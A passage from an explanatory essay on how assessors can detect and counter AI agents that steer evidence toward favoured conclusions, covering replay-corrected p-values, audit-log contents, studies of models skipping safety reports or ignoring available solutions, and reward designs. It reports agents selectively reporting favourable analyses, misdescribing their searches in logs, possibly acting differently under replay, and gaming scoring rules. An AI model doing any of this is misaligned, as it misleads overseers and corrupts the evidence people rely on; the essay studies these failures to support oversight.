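2. Run the agent's original code on each subsample, and sort the subsamples by whether the p-value is at or below the reported one.
3. Start a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt, and record how often it picks the same analysis. Call this rate a in the favourable group and b in the other.
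4. Calculate the corrected p-value as p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b), where p is the reported p-value, and divide it by p to get λ.

In one application, Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna to lead with the most compelling finding in a brief for a pro-immigration think tank. The model reported a negative effect of immigration on support for government responsibility for the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. Fresh copies of the model picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. These rates, a = 0.158 and b = 0.064, give a λ of about 2.4 and a corrected p-value of about 0.030, which is weaker evidence than the original p-value suggested but still below 0.05.

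That analysis had an m-value of 0.23, so it was unremarkable among the analyses that other agents had tried. The m-value can miss this kind of selection because it compares the agent with other agents, and if all the agents prefer significant results, none stands out. Replay compares how the same agent behaves when it gets different results.

The correction brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%. With GPT-6-Luna, the rate was 5.1% in the simulated trial, using 640 replays for each dataset, and 5.9% in data from three real studies to which the researchers had added a treatment with no effect. The correction also misses some real effects. When the programme had a moderate effect on employment, a test fixed in advance detected it 79% of the time and the replay test 50% of the time.

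Asking the agent to correct its own p-value takes less computation but is unreliable. In another application, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications it had tried and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70 to allow for them. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. The count also omits analyses the agent would have tried if the early results had looked different.

### When the correction can be trusted

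The correction rests on several assumptions:

- The data consist of independent units, such as people or restaurants, that the assessor can subsample. This rules out a single time series.
- The person using the agent wrote the prompt without looking at the data, and didn't revise it in response to results.
- The agent's code is correct, and the agent accurately describes the analysis it chose.
- Each analysis would give a valid p-value if someone had fixed it in advance.
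- The agent picks the same analysis often enough for the replays to measure. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, no replay picked it again, and the method then treats the result as not significant.
- The agent's choice depends on the results about as strongly in a small subsample as in the full data. Running more replays cannot correct a mismatch here.

The test also works only if the agent behaves in a replay as it did originally. In early trials, agents noticed that the subsamples didn't match the sample sizes in the documentation, and spent time trying to explain the difference. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore updated the documentation for every replay. An agent trying to hide its selection could still behave differently in replays, and could also misdescribe its analysis.

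### Which tests work for newly gathered data

The robot decides which data will exist, so some of these methods need changes before an assessor can use them on it.

| Test | What it needs for fixed data | What it needs for newly gathered data |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling untried conditions | A new dataset | Trips in those conditions |
| Comparison with other searches | Other analyses of the same data | Searchers that collect their own data, or a comparison with random choice |
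| Replay on altered results | Subsamples of the data | A simulator for each hypothesis |
| Changing what the agent expects before it chooses | Control over what it is told | Control over what it is told |

Sampling untried conditions needs no change. Comparing searches takes more work, because each searcher has to collect its own data. *Competition and moral behavior* describes a project of this kind, in which 45 teams each designed an experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally. Across 18,123 participants, the project found a small harmful effect on average, but the results varied far more between designs than chance would explain. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* examines 11 such comparisons and finds a median heterogeneity factor of 3.36, meaning the results were over three times as spread out as sampling error alone would make them. The choice of experiment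 can therefore change the result substantially, even when nobody is trying to steer it.

An m-value for newly gathered data would reflect both this variation and luck. Nine clean rainy trips in a row happen 13% of the time on an unsafe short cut, so a robot that reports a higher credence than others may just have been lucky. The assessor has to allow for the spread expected from chance before treating an unusual result as a sign of steering.

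An easier comparison is with randomly chosen experiments. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents ran experiments to diagnose a fault in an organism. Of their 6,596 experiments, 24.1% could separate the true fault from an alternative, compared with 19.2% under random choice. The agents usually found such evidence anyway and ran a median of 16 more experiments afterwards, but they made little use of the evidence. This comparison relied on knowing the true fault, but an assessor who doesn't know it can count the experiments for which the rival hypotheses predict different results.

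For the robot, those are the rainy trips. If it rains one day in four, a robot that chose its days at random would have only a 0.3% chance of making 20 trips on separate days and staying dry on all of them. Twenty dry trips would show that the robot avoids rain, but not why it does.

Replay is harder to carry over because the robot's log contains results only for the trips it made. If a replayed robot chooses to drive in the rain, the assessor has no recorded result to give it. The assessor can use a simulator instead, which requires knowing how often accidents would happen under each hypothesis, but not whether the short cut is safe.

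The robot that repeats the slanted test up to four times records only the last result. If the assessor ran this robot many times on a simulated unsafe short cut, it would record a pass about 3.1 times as often as the single test shown in its log would produce one. This factor plays the same role as the selection multiplier, so the assessor can use it in Bayes' rule to correct the inflated credence after a recorded pass. As in the averaging check, the simulator's accident rates must not come from the robot's own model.

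Simulated tasks can also show how an agent divides its effort. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) built a simulated laboratory in which an agent with a limited budget can measure new candidates or re-test promising ones. Three of five language models used most of the budget on re-testing. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced this, which suggests that they re-tested because they lacked ideas for new candidates rather than to protect a favoured one.

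If the robot has made some rainy trips, an assessor may be able to learn more from the log without a simulator. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) shows how to run exact statistical tests when earlier results influenced later choices. The assessor generates alternative sequences of choices, weights them by how likely the agent's rule was to produce them, and checks whether the real data are unusual in comparison. This could test whether accidents depend on the weather even if the robot drove less in the rain after each accident. But the assessor needs to know how probable each trip was when the robot chose it.

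Changing what the agent expects is the easiest test to carry over, because the assessor can stop the agent as soon as it has chosen, without needing any results. Luo and colleagues asked two systems to choose which datasets to test a method on. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score for each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the scores were hidden. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list whether or not it saw the scores, so its choices were just as one-sided but didn't depend on how good the results would look.

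### What the audit log must contain

Most of these tests need a record of how the agent worked as well as what it concluded. Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor check projects, half of which were flawed, for four kinds of flaw, including selective reporting. The auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

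For an agent that gathers its own data, the log should contain:

- **Every experiment the agent started**, with its time, conditions and result, including those it abandoned or repeated. Without this, the assessor cannot detect the robot that records only its last attempt.
- **The options available at each choice**, and the probability with which the agent chose each one if its rule involves chance. These allow comparisons with random choice and the tests for adaptively collected data.
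- **The agent's credence before each experiment**, and the chance it gave each result under each hypothesis. The assessor can then recalculate every update and compare the assumed accident rates with independent figures.
- **The rules for stopping and for reaching a verdict**, with the time the agent wrote them. A missing rule matters too, as Claude Code's verdicts showed.
- **The raw sensor readings, and anything the agent deleted or summarised.** Otherwise a robot that forgets its accidents would leave a log that looks clean.
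- **Everything needed to restart the agent from the same point**: the model version, prompt, tools, stored memory, random seeds and the reward in force at the time. Replay depends on these.

The agent's stated reasons are worth keeping, but they are weaker evidence than its actions. In the think-tank example, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and chose the one with the clearest negative estimate. In its log, it described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". But in the replays, it picked that analysis about two and a half times as often when the result was favourable.

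The agent should not be able to edit the log, and some entries should come from sources other than the agent. The operator's system should record each of the robot's trips before the robot sets out, so that the log includes abandoned trips. The weather data should come from a station that can distinguish drizzle from rain.

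## Measuring whether people and AI models look for unwelcome evidence

An assessor can also test an agent before it has built up a log, by offering it evidence that it is free to refuse. As in the earlier test of motive, the assessor changes one thing at a time, such as what the agent must give up to look or what will happen after bad news. The assessor also works out how often an agent would refuse if it cared only about making a good decision. If the agent refuses more often than that, there must be another reason, though it may just be carelessness.

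### Moral wiggle room

In the best-known experiment of this kind on people, published in 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked participants to choose between option A, which paid the chooser $6, and option B, which paid the chooser $5. In one version, a second participant got $1 from A and $5 from B, so choosing B cost the chooser $1 and gave the other person $4 more. In the other version, the second participant's payments were swapped, which made A better for both. The two versions were equally likely, and choosers could click a button to find out for free which one they were in.

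*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) compares the original experiment with a replication. In the original, 74% of choosers picked the fair option, B, when they could see all the payments. Only 37% did when they had to click to see them, and about half of all choosers never clicked. Larson and Capra suspected that people might be avoiding the click itself, so they gave each chooser two folders, one that revealed the payments and one that didn't. Both took the same effort to open, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. In this small study of 54 students, half of them choosers, 53% still opened the uninformative folder, and the share choosing fairly fell from 78% to 22%.

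*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 56 such comparisons with 6,531 participants and found a smaller effect. About 40% of people avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters supplied it. The size of the effect can depend on who the other person is. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, about two-thirds of people avoided the information whichever party their partner supported. But the option to avoid it raised selfish choices by about 32 points when the partner supported the same party, and by about 21 points when the partner supported the opposing one.

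A chooser who would pick B if they knew it was fairer has a reason to click, so we need to explain why they don't. Suppose that knowingly taking A at the other person's expense would make them feel guilt equivalent to losing more than $1. If they click, they end up with $6 half the time and $5 half the time, for an average of $5.50. If they take A without clicking, they get $6 minus whatever guilt they feel at a 50% chance of having hurt someone. Not clicking is better for them only if that guilt is equivalent to losing less than $0.50, which is less than half of what they would feel if they knew. If guilt rose in proportion to credence, they would click. By the curvature test, they avoid the evidence only because their payoff is concave.

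### Ignorance without a motive

People also avoid information when ignorance does not protect their image. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, studied 4,626 people and added a control condition in which the chooser's payment went to a third person. Choosers in the control could not profit from looking innocent, so concern for their image gave them no reason to avoid the information. In the first of four studies, 67% avoided it in the standard version and 55% in the control. Across the studies, image concerns explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. The usual method, which compares how many people avoid the information with how many are openly selfish, would have given a figure above 50%.

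Exley and Kessler then paid the chooser the same amount for either option, so looking could only help the other person. Between 44% and 47% still didn't look, although over 90% of people picked the better option for the other person when they could see the payments. Many seem to have been confused, inattentive or lazy. Requiring people to decide whether to look, before they could choose an option, cut avoidance from 47% to 25%. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found a similar pattern in the original game. The share of people who stayed ignorant was 45% when they had to click to learn the payments, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant.

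Vu and colleagues attribute avoidance mainly to selfishness, because people who avoid the information usually take the selfish option. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) reply in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* that uninformed people know only which option pays them more, so anyone who didn't look, for whatever reason, would take that option. In their own experiment, 22.5% of people stayed ignorant when dividing money between themselves and a charity, compared with 20.4% when dividing it between two charities, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 13.5% stayed ignorant when the choice involved no trade-off.

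The same participants faced all three situations, which helps separate the motives. About 41% of the refusals to look when the chooser's own money was at stake came from people who looked in both other situations. Those people may well have been protecting themselves from something they didn't want to know, but a third of these refusals came from people who never looked in any situation.

Charging people to stay ignorant gives stronger evidence of a motive, because laziness wouldn't explain why they pay. Serra Garcia and Szech (2019) varied the price of leaving an envelope closed. On average, people paid to keep it closed when its contents had moral consequences, but most paid to open it when the contents had none. An assessor could test the robot in a similar way by making it take longer to refuse a rainy trip than to complete one.

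### Looking longer at the first choice

People also look at evidence unevenly when they have no personal stake in the question. In the first experiment in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2022), 28 people saw two patches of dots for 0.7 seconds each, said which patch had more dots, and rated their confidence. They then had four seconds to look again, switching between the patches as they liked, before choosing a second time.

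People spent longer looking at the patch they had already chosen, especially if they were confident, and the more extra time they gave it, the less likely they were to change their minds. A longer look may also reveal fewer dots than the first glance suggested, so a Bayesian could not expect it to strengthen the belief on average, even though it seems like a way to protect the first answer.

In a second experiment, 18 people did the task with an eye tracker. In one session they looked freely. In the other, the experimenters set the viewing times, and on two-thirds of the trials they showed one patch for three times as long as the other. The extra time in that session had no detectable effect on the second choice. After allowing for the actual number of dots, Kaanders and colleagues found that the average effect of viewing time on that choice was 0.148 with free viewing and 0.016 with fixed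 viewing.

Kaanders and colleagues conclude that evidence affects people's later choices more when they have chosen to gather it. A simpler explanation also fits the result. People who already lean towards keeping their answer may look at it for longer, without the looking itself having any effect. This would also explain why viewing times set by the experimenter had no effect. Kaanders and colleagues reject this explanation because viewing time predicted confidence in the second choice in only one of the two experiments, but their results section reports that relationship in both. The study is good evidence that people look unevenly, but weaker evidence that doing so entrenches their beliefs.

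### Offering AI models a safety report

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) offered four AI models optional evidence. Each scenario puts the model in charge of a launch, for example as a clinical director introducing an emergency triage assistant. The model first chooses whether to inspect a safety report or skip it and launch. If it inspects the report, it sees a finding and then halts the launch, goes ahead, or goes ahead with a partial fix. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and a halted one earns 0.

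The prompt states how often such reports contain an issue (10%, 40% or 70%), how serious the issues tend to be, and how many points are deducted for inspecting (0, 10, 30 or 60). Tafveez combined these with five fields of work and three ways of presenting the evidence, and added a condition in which the threat of a review replaced the point deduction. This gave 900 scenarios, each run five times per model. The table shows the share of cases in which the model inspected a report that was directly available.

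| Model | Overall | Negligible issues | High-severity issues | 10% chance of an issue | 70% chance of an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

After opening a report, the models halted in 88% to 100% of the cases that called for it. Opus 4.8 halted least often overall, in 53% of the cases it inspected, compared with 71% for o3. Tafveez concludes that looking and caution are separate traits. But the halting rates must differ partly because Opus 4.8 opened many more reports on negligible issues, where halting would have been wrong.

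### Which skips are mistakes

The payoffs make it possible to calculate when looking is worth its price. Let p be the stated chance of an issue and c the cost of inspecting. Suppose that every issue would make the launch fail, and that a model which found one would halt. The expected points are then

If it skips: 100 × (1 − p) − 150 × p

If it inspects: 100 × (1 − p) + 0 × p − c

The difference is 150p − c, so looking pays when it costs less than 150 times the chance of an issue.

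| Chance of an issue | Most that looking is worth | Prices at which skipping is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 points | 0 and 10 |
| 40% | 60 points | 0, 10 and 30 (60 breaks even) |
| 70% | 105 points | 0, 10, 30 and 60 |

Many issues would not sink a launch, and looking is worth less for those. If an issue causes failure with probability f, going ahead regardless earns 100 − 250f on average, so halting is better only if f is above 0.4. The prompt doesn't give f, and the model has to guess it from the description. (A partial fix could make looking worth more than the table allows, but only by cutting the chance of failure by over 60 percentage points.)

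Skipping is therefore most clearly a mistake when a serious issue is likely. If there is a 70% chance of an issue that would sink the launch, looking is worthwhile at every point deduction Tafveez tested. If the chance is 10% and looking deducts 30 or 60 points, skipping is correct however serious the issue. Spending points to look for negligible issues is also a mistake, because according to the prompt they affect no users and need no fix before launch. Opus 4.8 still inspected in 85% of those cases, so its overall inspection rate of 96% reflects a habit of looking more than a calculation of whether looking was worth the points.

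All the models responded to the severity of an issue, but too little to its probability. As the chance of an issue rises from 10% to 70%, the maximum value of inspecting rises sevenfold, but the models' inspection rates rose by at most 21 percentage points. The o3 model inspected slightly less often at 70% than at 40%. This is a failure to value evidence properly, but it isn't a sign of steering because it doesn't favour any particular belief.

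### Costs, duties and threats

In a second experiment, Tafveez used 50 scenarios to separate the effect of giving up points to inspect from the effect of what follows a finding. The model had to give up either 0 or 60 points to inspect. In one condition, it didn't have to act on what it found. In another, it had to fix any issue it found. In a third, it had to fix the issue and the project might be delayed or cancelled as a result.

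| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, duty to fix and possible cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

The price of inspecting had the largest effect. At least some of that effect was reasonable, since paying 60 points to inspect gains nothing unless the chance of an issue is above 40%. The duty alone had little effect. When inspecting was free and the prompt didn't mention cancellation, o3 inspected in 86% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 96%. When inspecting cost 60 points, adding the duty without the threat of cancellation raised inspection from 33% to 47% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 92% for Opus 4.8, whereas someone avoiding information to escape responsibility would inspect less.

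Tafveez also had another AI model classify the written reasons for skipping. It found none that treated ignorance as useful, even though it checked for that first. Tafveez concludes that the models avoided costs and threats to their payoff, and that there was almost no sign they avoided the duties that come with knowing.

The threat to the payoff matters more for belief-steering, though. When looking was free, o3 looked 86% of the time, but only 40% when a finding might cancel the project. The evidence was just as informative, but o3 could no longer decide freely what to do about it. Refusing to look can then be the better choice if the issue is minor. For example, if an issue had a 10% chance of sinking the launch, going ahead would earn 75 points on average, and a finding that led to cancellation would reduce that to 0. Similarly, the permission-seeking robot refuses a free test at a credence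 of 0.85 because someone else's rule determines what happens after the result. If o3 skipped the reports for this reason, it was engaging in biased experimentation.

The evidence for that is limited to one model and a few dozen scenarios, some of which Tafveez chose because models had inspected less in them before. The wording of the threat also mattered. In the main benchmark, one condition included a warning that merely requesting the report could trigger a review and cancel the project. With that warning, three models inspected almost every time, and o3 also inspected more often. Tafveez suggests that such wording makes inspection look like a required procedure.

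Wording changes also affected other close decisions. Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped a set of vague background records, then rewrote the prompt to mention a named report that might exist. This changed 48% to 80% of the decisions, but the models mentioned the new wording in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. By contrast, when Tafveez raised the stated chance of an issue, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase at least 92% of the time but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

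A control like Exley and Kessler's would help show why o3 skipped the free report. The experimenter could keep the same warning about cancellation but guarantee o3 its points whatever happened to the project. If o3 still skipped the report, the wording would be the more likely cause.

### Confirming a guess with nothing at stake

A model can also fail to seek contrary evidence when it has no reason to prefer any answer. Psychologists have studied this in people since 1960, when Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Participants often guessed a narrower rule, such as even numbers rising by two, and tested it with triples like 8, 10, 12. Because these also fit the true rule, testing them could not reveal the mistake.

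*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule. Those six had tried about 1.8 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the participants whose first announcement was wrong.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models from 2025 or earlier a similar task, with a range of hidden rules and up to 45 tests per game. They compared an ordinary prompt with two that psychologists had devised for people. Think-in-Opposites is an instruction to pick a property of the last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. Dual-Goal is an instruction to find two rules at once, called DAX and MED, where MED covers every triple that DAX excludes. A triple that breaks the DAX rule then counts as an example of MED instead of a failure.

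The table shows the models that reason at length before answering. The share of confirming tests is the share of proposed triples that fitted the model's current guess, calculated from the ratios Jhaveri and colleagues report.

| Model | Success, ordinary prompt | Confirming tests | Success, Dual-Goal | Confirming tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 87% | 40% | 65% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 84% | 58% | 71% |
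| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 88% | 60% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 76% | 50% | 62% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 74% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% | 60% | 78% | 56% |

Averaged over both special prompts, these models' success rose from 42% to 56%. Models that answered without long reasoning averaged 19% with the ordinary prompt, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on examples of the better testing behaviour, and the improvement carried over to a different discovery task and to correcting mistakes in mathematics.

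Nobody rewarded these models for a particular rule, and a short instruction was often enough to make them test more widely. Both facts fit a poor search habit better than an attempt to protect a belief. But confirming tests don't fully explain the failures. With long reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its share of confirming tests also rose, from about 67% to 88%.

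### When a confirming test can still fail

In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that a test someone expects to come out positive can still prove them wrong, depending on how their guess relates to the true rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the cases. A positive test is an example that fits the guess, and a negative test is one that doesn't.

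| How the guess relates to the true rule | Tests that can disprove it |
|---|---|
| Too narrow | Negative only |
| Too broad | Positive only |
| Partly overlapping, or entirely separate | Either |

For example, if the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and you guess "any increasing numbers", testing 1, 5, 9 would disprove your guess, because you would expect a yes and get a no. A negative test such as 9, 5, 1 would not disprove it, because you would expect a no and get one.

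If the delivery robot believes the short cut is safe in all weathers, it expects every trip to end without an accident, so every trip is a positive test. But only the rainy trips can count against the belief. An assessor should therefore ask whether the rival hypotheses predict different results for a test, rather than whether the agent expected a good result.

FalsifyBench uses categories instead of numbers, and starts each game with examples that suggest too narrow a guess. A player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and guess "vertebrates" when the rule is "animals". Only testing an example that isn't a vertebrate, such as an insect, can then show that the rule is broader. Bertolazzi and colleagues ran 100 games of up to 20 turns with each of 12 models.

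The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. Other models included GLM-5 (58%), DeepSeek-V3.1 (41%), MiniMax-M2.5 (35%), Qwen3.5-9B (21%) and GPT-5-Nano (12%). Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across all 12 models, those with a higher share of positive tests tended to find the rule less often (rank correlation −0.78).

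Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation depends on the design of the game. They found that, for nearly all the models, guesses were narrower than the true rule on more than half of the turns. Positive testing would have been an advantage in a game that encouraged overly broad guesses. Models also failed because they guessed the wrong kind of rule. In 98% of the games that GLM-5 lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about spelling, such as words that start with the same letter.

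### Overlooking help in plain view

Agents can also ignore evidence that would plainly help them. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions inside the working environments of AI agents. For command-line and programming tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's folder. For everyday digital tasks, such as managing emails and calendars, a command returned the solution, and its help text said so.

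| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Programming | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday digital tasks | over 90% | under 7% |

Agents with only a basic command line used the solution roughly twice as often as agents that also had a dedicated file editor. Some agents may have left the solution alone because using it looked like cheating, but that doesn't easily explain this difference. More reasoning also increased use. On the command-line tasks, one model used the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Telling agents to investigate every file they found increased use too, while training them on a narrow range of tasks reduced it. Even with the best settings, agents ignored the solution in most runs.

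An assessor who finds an unopened file of accident reports in the robot's folder therefore can't conclude that the robot was avoiding bad news. A better test is to put the same file in the same place at two different credences that the short cut is safe. If the file would settle the question, a robot that bears the consequences of accidents has more reason to open it at a credence of 0.85 than at 0.4, whereas the permission-seeking robot has reason to open it at 0.4 and to leave it closed at 0.85. A merely careless robot should miss the file about equally often at both credences.

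## Arranging data collection so that steering does not pay

A designer who controls an agent's reward, its tests or the rule for acting on its beliefs can remove the reason or the opportunity to steer without first detecting steering. The delivery robot steers only because it gets a reward of 1 for having permission, so the reward is the natural place to start.

### Letting the agent bear the consequences

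Suppose the operator drops the permission reward and gives the robot the operator's stakes, a gain of 1 from using a safe short cut and a loss of 4 from using an unsafe one. By Good's theorem, the robot is then willing to gather free evidence at any credence, including 0.85.

The designer has to set the stakes correctly. With a gain of 1 and a loss of L, the robot uses the short cut once its credence passes L/(1 + L). If the designer set the loss at 1 instead of 4, the robot would still investigate honestly, but it would then use the short cut once its credence passed 0.5 instead of 0.8.

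If accidents during testing also count against the robot, it risks a penalty each time it tests. Suppose it can plan up to 15 rainy trips, stopping at the first accident. Starting from 0.4, the plan is worth about 0.26 to the robot because it leads to better decisions, but it causes about 0.63 accidents on average. The robot will therefore refuse the plan if the penalty per accident is more than about 0.41. This is ordinary under-exploration, and it may be the right choice for one robot on one road. If a whole fleet would benefit from the answer, the operator may have to absorb the losses from test accidents.

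### Rewarding accuracy

The operator could instead pay the robot for good predictions. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) gives the standard definition: a scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, is a proper score in which lower is better. If an accident has probability q and the robot reports r, its expected penalty is

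q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only if the report is honest. The second term depends on the question, not the report, so a robot that picks its own questions can reduce its penalty by picking easy ones. A dry trip has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. At a credence of 0.4, a rainy trip has an accident probability of 0.124 and an expected penalty of about 0.11. If the operator rewards a low average penalty, the robot does best by driving only in dry weather, where it forecasts honestly every time but learns nothing about the rain.

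Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p) should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. Some forecasting sites score people relative to the crowd, but this doesn't remove the incentive to skip questions if the site averages the scores. Adding up the scores does remove it, but people can then gain by copying the crowd's average forecast on every question.

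The operator could avoid both problems by rewarding total improvement over a fixed reference forecast, such as 1% in dry weather and 12.4% in rain. The robot would then get no reward for dry trips or for copying the reference. But it would have a reason to keep driving in the rain after settling the question, even on an unsafe short cut, because only rainy trips would be rewarded. It is therefore safer for the operator to choose the questions.

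*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that all proper scores reward honest reports, but some give a forecaster more reason than others to put effort into gathering evidence before reporting.

Another problem arises when the forecasts determine which action the operator takes. This example is adapted from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). The chance of arriving on time is 50% on one delivery route and 25% on a second, and the operator uses whichever route the robot rates higher. If the robot is honest, the operator takes the first route and the robot expects a penalty of 0.25. If it rates the first route at 20%, the operator takes the second, where an honest forecast has an expected penalty of only 0.19. The robot therefore gains by underrating the better route, and nobody can check that false forecast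 against a result because the operator doesn't take the route.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, study when experts have a reason to be honest about every action. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates their main condition: the decision-maker must choose at random and give every action some chance. Randomising is not enough, however. In a variant of the route example, the operator picks a route at random a third of the time, and the robot still does slightly better by reporting 40% for both. The operator can fix this by dividing each score by the probability of choosing that route, because both routes then count equally in the expected score.

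The drawback of the random draw is that the operator must sometimes take an action that looks worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reduces this problem by having two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. The operator can then leave the most dangerous-looking actions out of the draw, but loses the guarantee of honest forecasts about those actions.

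### Rewarding information

Rewarding the robot for reducing its uncertainty gives it a reason to choose hard questions. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a credence p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected information gain of an experiment is then

expected information gain = H(prior) − average of H(posterior)

The average covers the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. From a prior of 0.4, the available tests compare as follows:

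| Test | Chance of permission | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry trip | 0 | 0 |
| One rainy trip | 0 | 0.05 |
| Slanted test | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Decisive test | 0.40 | 0.67 |

A robot that seeks information picks the decisive test instead of the slanted one that a robot seeking permission would pick. It also keeps testing at a credence of 0.85, where a decisive test is still expected to yield 0.42 nats of information.

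Exact information gain is hard to compute for large models, so many systems reward surprise or novelty instead. An agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, which stays surprising even though the agent learns nothing from it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that the simplest version, which rewards raw prediction error, failed completely in an environment with random elements. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty reward spent two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television as a goal-directed agent did.

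Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) got better results in *CIG* by rewarding disagreement among several models trained on the same data. The models' predictions differ where there is still something to learn, but converge on treating static as unpredictable. On three maze-like tasks with added noise, methods of this kind kept succeeding, while the success rates of the others fell to nearly zero.

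Rewarding an agent for gaining information also rewards it for learning irrelevant facts, even if the information is measured exactly. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) warns that a purely curious agent may spend its lifetime collecting information it will never use. The designer should therefore reward only information about the question that matters, which here is whether the short cut is safe.

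The measure also relies on the agent's own model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that, when the model is wrong, expected information gain can favour experiments that only appear informative. The robot that records drizzle as rain would expect to gain 0.05 nats of information from each drizzly trip but would learn nothing.

The agent can also overlook the experiment that would expose its mistake. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two experiments. In the agent's model, the average result of the first is unknown and the average result of the second is fixed at zero, but the second's true average isn't zero. An agent that maximises information about the unknown average always picks the first experiment and never discovers the error. Similarly, a robot whose model rules out any effect of rain would see no reason to test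 in the rain.

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to propose a change to the model together with an experiment that would show whether the change is needed. They compare how well predictions made before each result fit the data with how well the whole current model can fit them after the fact:

evidence = P(results given the advance predictions) / P(results given the best-fitting version of the current model)

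If the current model contains the truth, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the agent checks. In simulations with up to 32 experiments per case, the method recovered 89.5% of missing mechanisms, compared with 57.75% when choosing experiments on which the current candidates disagreed. The method can only add mechanisms from a list the designers supply, but when the true mechanism was not on the list, it reported the absence 88% of the time.

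Finally, seeking novelty can be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that explore enough to eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. They prove that, unless near-perfect rewards are available forever, such an agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. An information reward therefore needs a separate penalty for damage.

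### Committing to the tests in advance

If the designer can't fix the robot's motive, the operator can limit its choices by requiring it to announce its tests and stopping rule beforehand and report every result. The robot can no longer run the slanted test four times and record only the pass, so its chance of permission falls from 0.71 back to 0.5. But it can still commit to the slanted test, or to a hundred dry trips, so the operator has to approve the plan as well as enforce it.

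A commitment can include a rule for stopping early. A fixed plan of 15 rainy trips on an unsafe short cut would cause three accidents on average. If a short cut passes only when all 15 trips are free of accidents, the plan can end at the first accident. This reduces the average to just under one, and the same short cuts still pass.

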